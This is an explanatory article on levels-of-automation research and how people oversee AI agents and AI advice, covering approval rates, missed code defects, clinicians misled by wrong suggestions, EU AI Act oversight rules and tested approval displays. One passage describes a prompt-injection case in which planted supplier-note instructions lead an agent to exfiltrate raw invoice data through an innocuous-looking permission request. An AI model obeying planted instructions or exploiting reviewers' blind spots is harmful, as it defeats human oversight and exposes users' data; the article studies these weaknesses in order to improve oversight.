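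Research on realistic work gives some support to the prediction about workload. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, compared three levels of automation in railway signalling. Workload fell as automation increased, even when trains were disrupted, and differences in performance between participants were smallest at the highest level of automation.

### Do levels describe the work?

Other critics thought the model led designers to ask the wrong question. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked the idea that designers can hand some of a job's tasks to a machine and leave the rest unchanged. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the form of Fitts's list.) A pilot with a flight computer does less of the flying, but has to program the computer, remember which mode it is in and work out what it will do next. These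 tasks weren't on the original list, so nobody allocated them. Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and machines can work together.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that this misdescribed their approach. They had already written in the summary of their 2000 paper that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and their procedure tests each design for such changes. This is a fair defence of their premises but a less convincing defence of their method, because a designer working through the four types is not prompted to list the new tasks that the automation creates.

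The same exchange concerned the concepts used to judge a design under the model. Dekker and Woods, and later Dekker with Erik Hollnagel, called concepts such as situation awareness and complacency "folk models". They argued that such words relabel an event without explaining it. If investigators infer complacency from a missed failure and then use complacency to explain why the operator missed it, no evidence could prove them wrong.

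The 2008 reply defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust. Researchers can measure each of them separately from performance, for example by freezing a simulation, blanking the screen and asking people what was on it, or by recording physiological signs of effort. Somebody can understand a situation perfectly and still respond badly, so situation awareness is different from good performance. The reply did not make the same case for complacency. The Berlin experiments made a better case for it because they recorded people's checks, which gave evidence of complacency that did not depend on the error.

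Practitioners have had trouble applying the levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that describes how several airlines started with a strict hierarchy of automation levels for their pilots and later gave it up. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer in different combinations, which do not form a hierarchy. Jamieson and Skraaning had similar trouble when they tried to calculate the level of automation in six nuclear scenarios from the number of automatic devices at work and how long each was active. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used.

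The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy. The board thought the levels drew attention to the machine and away from how people and machines share the work. A single level also hides that a mission contains many functions, and that their division between people and machines can change from one phase to the next. The board proposed that designers specify who performs each function in each phase.

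Much of this applies to the habit of giving a whole system one number, which the 2000 model was meant to replace. The model already allows each function its own level, and a designer can choose different levels for take-off and cruise. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argued that simplifying the approach in some places and elaborating it in others could make it more useful to designers. But each elaboration makes it harder to say which of two systems is more automated, and the lumberjack effect depends on that comparison.

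Matthew Johnson and colleagues, who design robots to work in teams with people, objected that knowing who performs a function is not enough. *Coactive Design* (2014) starts from interdependence, the ways each party needs the other. For every part of a task, the designer asks who could do it and who could help. The design must then let each party see what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and influence it. For example, two robots that act unless vetoed are both at level 6, even if only one shows its intended path early enough for a person to veto it. The 2000 procedure should reveal this difference when the designer tests situation awareness, but Johnson's method makes the designer address it from the start.

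Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, questioned in 2020 whether more automation has to mean less human control, and put the two on separate axes. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture, decides when to take it and can override the settings. The model's four types can describe this camera quite well, since the machine and the photographer control different functions. But the example undermines any single scale that runs from human control to automation. The two can still conflict within a particular decision, as when a car's airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it.

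### Letting the person set the level

If the right level of automation varies with the task and the situation, the designer need not fix it in advance. Christopher Miller and Parasuraman developed this idea in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (2007). In their approach, the operator delegates work to the machine as a manager delegates to staff, and decides each time how much to specify.

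They modeled their approach on a sports team's playbook. A coach can call a play by name, and the players know what to do. The operator of several drones might call a "watch this road" play and leave the software to choose the aircraft and the route. The operator can also forbid a dangerous area, pick the aircraft, or draw the whole route by hand. The software fills in whatever the operator has left open and reports if the plan is impossible. The operator and the software must share a model of the task that breaks goals into smaller steps, so that the operator can step in at any of them.

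Parasuraman, Miller and their colleagues tested such an interface in a simulated game of capture the flag, in which people supervised up to eight robots. People who could mix automated plays with manual steering did better than those restricted to one kind of control.

Delegation provides part of what the critics wanted, because it lets the division of work change during a mission and gives people a way to direct the machine. It may also help them catch failures, because someone who has specified a plan can compare the machine's behaviour with it. Winning a simulated game is only indirect evidence of this, since it does not show how often people notice the software carrying out a play wrongly.

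Giving instructions also takes effort. Miller and Parasuraman acknowledged that an operator who delegates more saves work but is less able to predict exactly what the machine will do. An overloaded operator is likely to leave the settings as they are, so the designer still has to choose a safe default level.

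## People checking AI advice and the work of AI agents

Parasuraman died in 2015, before today's AI agents existed. His experiments used engine gauges, radar screens and military displays, so citing them as evidence about AI requires an inference. Researchers have begun to test that inference with people who supervise AI agents or receive AI advice.

A coding agent is a language model that reads the user's files, works out what to change, edits the code and runs commands on the user's computer. Many ask permission before each command. In the 2000 model, such an agent acquires and analyses information almost entirely by itself, and its decisions are at level 5, which means it acts once the user approves.

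This combination makes the errors that Parasuraman described more likely. The user has often not read the files and knows the situation mainly through the agent's account. If the agent overlooks a problem, the user gets no alert and may do nothing, which is an omission error. If the agent proposes a harmful command, the user has little to check it against and may approve it, which is a commission error.

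*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, the request looks harmless to anyone who does not know how the agent made the file.

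Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many of them approve requests by reflex. But most commands are probably safe, and if one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may read plans more carefully than single commands, or they may just have more preferences about plans.

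Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm for an experiment in which one permission request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people may protect their own files better.

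### Finding defects in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what people do when they check an agent's work. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, and in two it failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants could hand in their work only after the checks passed, so they could hardly overlook a visible failure. The researchers told them in advance that the checks covered only basic functions.

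One task was to add up gym members' bills. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they were wrong as when they were right. Time was a better indicator of success, as they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

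People rarely failed for want of any checking at all. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognizing it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
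| Fixed the defect | 28 |

The five cases of unrecognized evidence resemble the "looking-but-not-seeing" of the Berlin experiments. The larger group of 23 were active, but nothing they did was likely to expose the defect. Some asked the agent to check its own code, which left the system that had made the mistake to choose what to test.

The study does not show that the agent made people worse at finding defects, because nobody reviewed the same code without an agent or wrote it by hand. Some participants may have lacked the skill to find them. Not every missed defect is a sign of complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense, either. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort. But someone who knowingly skips a check to save time should be less sure of the result, and most participants who missed a defect were confident.

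### Clinicians given wrong advice

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians received a language model's suggested diagnoses for rare blood diseases. The suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. When the model gave biased responses, much of the improvement disappeared, and further reasoning by the model did not restore it.

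The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the harm more precisely. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Expertise reduced the problem but did not remove it, as with the pilots on Parasuraman's simulator. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how any product performs.

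People who know a subject well can, however, correct an AI system and benefit from it at the same time. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports a randomized trial of a language model called AMIE. General cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of its responses. They usually caught the fabrications, and cardiologists with the model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5 per cent includes only fabrications the cardiologists reported, not any they overlooked.

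### Where AI differs from older automation

Participants in Parasuraman's engine-monitoring experiment could catch a failure by looking at a gauge that was independent of the automation and showed plainly whether an engine was faulty. A wrong paragraph or program often comes with no such independent check. It can look just like a correct one, and the reader has to find the evidence against it, for instance by thinking of the refund test. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent, assured language makes people more likely to accept errors, but the studies it covers had not tested this directly.

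Checking an AI system's work also takes longer than glancing at a gauge, and can take nearly as long as doing the work by hand. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. If a task takes an hour by hand and its result takes 50 minutes to verify, a person who delegates the task and checks it properly saves at most ten minutes. Most people who delegate hope to save more than that, so they have a strong reason to check less.

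The 2010 model in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* explains errors by where people direct their attention, so it does not cover people who lack the knowledge to verify the machine's output, however closely they look. AI systems now let people produce work they could not have done themselves. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. A beginner who misses a defect may be paying full attention, so a reminder to be vigilant would achieve little.

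Parasuraman's work applies best when the user is competent, has other things to do and could check the output against independent information, as when a programmer approves commands in a familiar project. It applies less well when a novice accepts a long program or a legal argument from an AI.

### Oversight in law and policy

Lawmakers have drawn on this research. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to select staff. Under Article 14, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also requires providers to help overseers remember that they may trust the output too readily, a tendency the Act calls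 automation bias.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For AI inside products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Most of the technical standards meant to help companies comply are still unfinished, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

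Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a risk that providers will treat the clause on automation bias as a duty to put up a notice. The experiments suggest that a notice would do little to reduce the bias. The Berlin researchers warned their students that the aid could be wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues told participants that the automatic checks were incomplete. Many people in both studies still accepted errors.

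Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the clause puts the duty on the provider, although much of the bias arises where people use the system. The provider controls the display and the instructions, but the employer decides how many cases each reviewer must handle and what happens to a reviewer who slows the work down. The Act does require employers and other deployers to assign oversight to competent people.

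Two people must separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face recognized at a distance, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. A second reviewer helps least when an error is hard for everyone to see. In the programming study, only one of 12 participants found the hardest silent defect. At that rate, two reviewers working independently would find it about 16 per cent of the time.

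The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, but that its size depends on the task, the interface and how accountable people are. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. It also cites a study in which clinicians became about 6 per cent worse at detecting tumours unaided after several months of AI-assisted work, which suggests that people overseeing AI can lose the skills they need to check it. Long-term evidence is scarce, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations.

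Oversight can be worth requiring even if people miss some errors. Faas and colleagues point out that a person can step in when a system malfunctions, and that somebody should answer for decisions that affect people's lives. Although the programmers caught only 39 per cent of the defects, their reviews were useful because the automatic checks had missed every defect they caught.

The organization may count on more protection than the reviewer provides. Suppose a reviewer catches 39 per cent of an agent's defects, and the company therefore gives the agent harder work, on which it makes twice as many. Then 22 per cent more defects reach customers than if the agent had done the easier work with no reviewer. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the researcher Johannes Walter said in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*.

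A signature can also make a reviewer responsible for errors that the design gave them little chance of finding. Such a design comes close to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse. An organization can measure how much protection review provides by planting known errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions "reliance drills" of this sort, but most approval procedures record only that someone clicked to approve.

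### Designs that researchers have tested

People seem to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but perhaps only briefly. In the programming study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11, though that figure comes from only six people. This pattern fits the 2010 model's feedback loops, in which a failure prompts more checking and a success prompts less. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

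Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. Participants then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognized defects more often. Some of this improvement may have come from practice.

Explanations from the AI system are a less dependable remedy for automation bias. According to the 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they do not consistently reduce it and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

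Hossain and colleagues tried to improve approval requests. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful, using one of four displays. People who saw a short description of the next action approved 55 per cent of the harmful requests. Those who saw the exact details of the action approved 43 per cent. When the display also included the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, people approved 32.5 per cent. The fourth display contained the same facts but combined them into a statement of what the action would do, such as sending the auditor a file built from raw invoice data, and placed it just above the decision buttons. People who used it approved 24 per cent, though the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance.

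The better displays made people slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. A typical decision took 33 seconds with the fourth display, compared with 16 with the first. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take nearly an hour. Harmful requests were far more common than they are likely to be in ordinary work, which probably kept the volunteers alert.

Anthropic has instead reduced the number of requests. Its "auto mode" automatically checks each action to block dangerous ones. In Anthropic's experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent). Human testers refused only six of those it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

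Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Auto mode was optional at the time, so differences in users and their work may explain part of the gap. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its results do not show whether people examine requests more carefully when they receive fewer of them. Users who see an automated check work well may also stop watching what it lets through.

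In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) proposes deciding separately for each part of a job whether a machine or a person should check it. In a demonstration on part of an aircraft wing, an AI-generated design program had to pass 23 automatic checks before engineers could use it. When a later stress calculation gave favourable numbers without enough evidence that they were accurate, the procedure did not accept them but left the question to engineering judgement. The demonstration did not measure how often engineers judge such questions correctly. Like those in the programming study, its automatic checks can find only the faults that somebody thought to test for.
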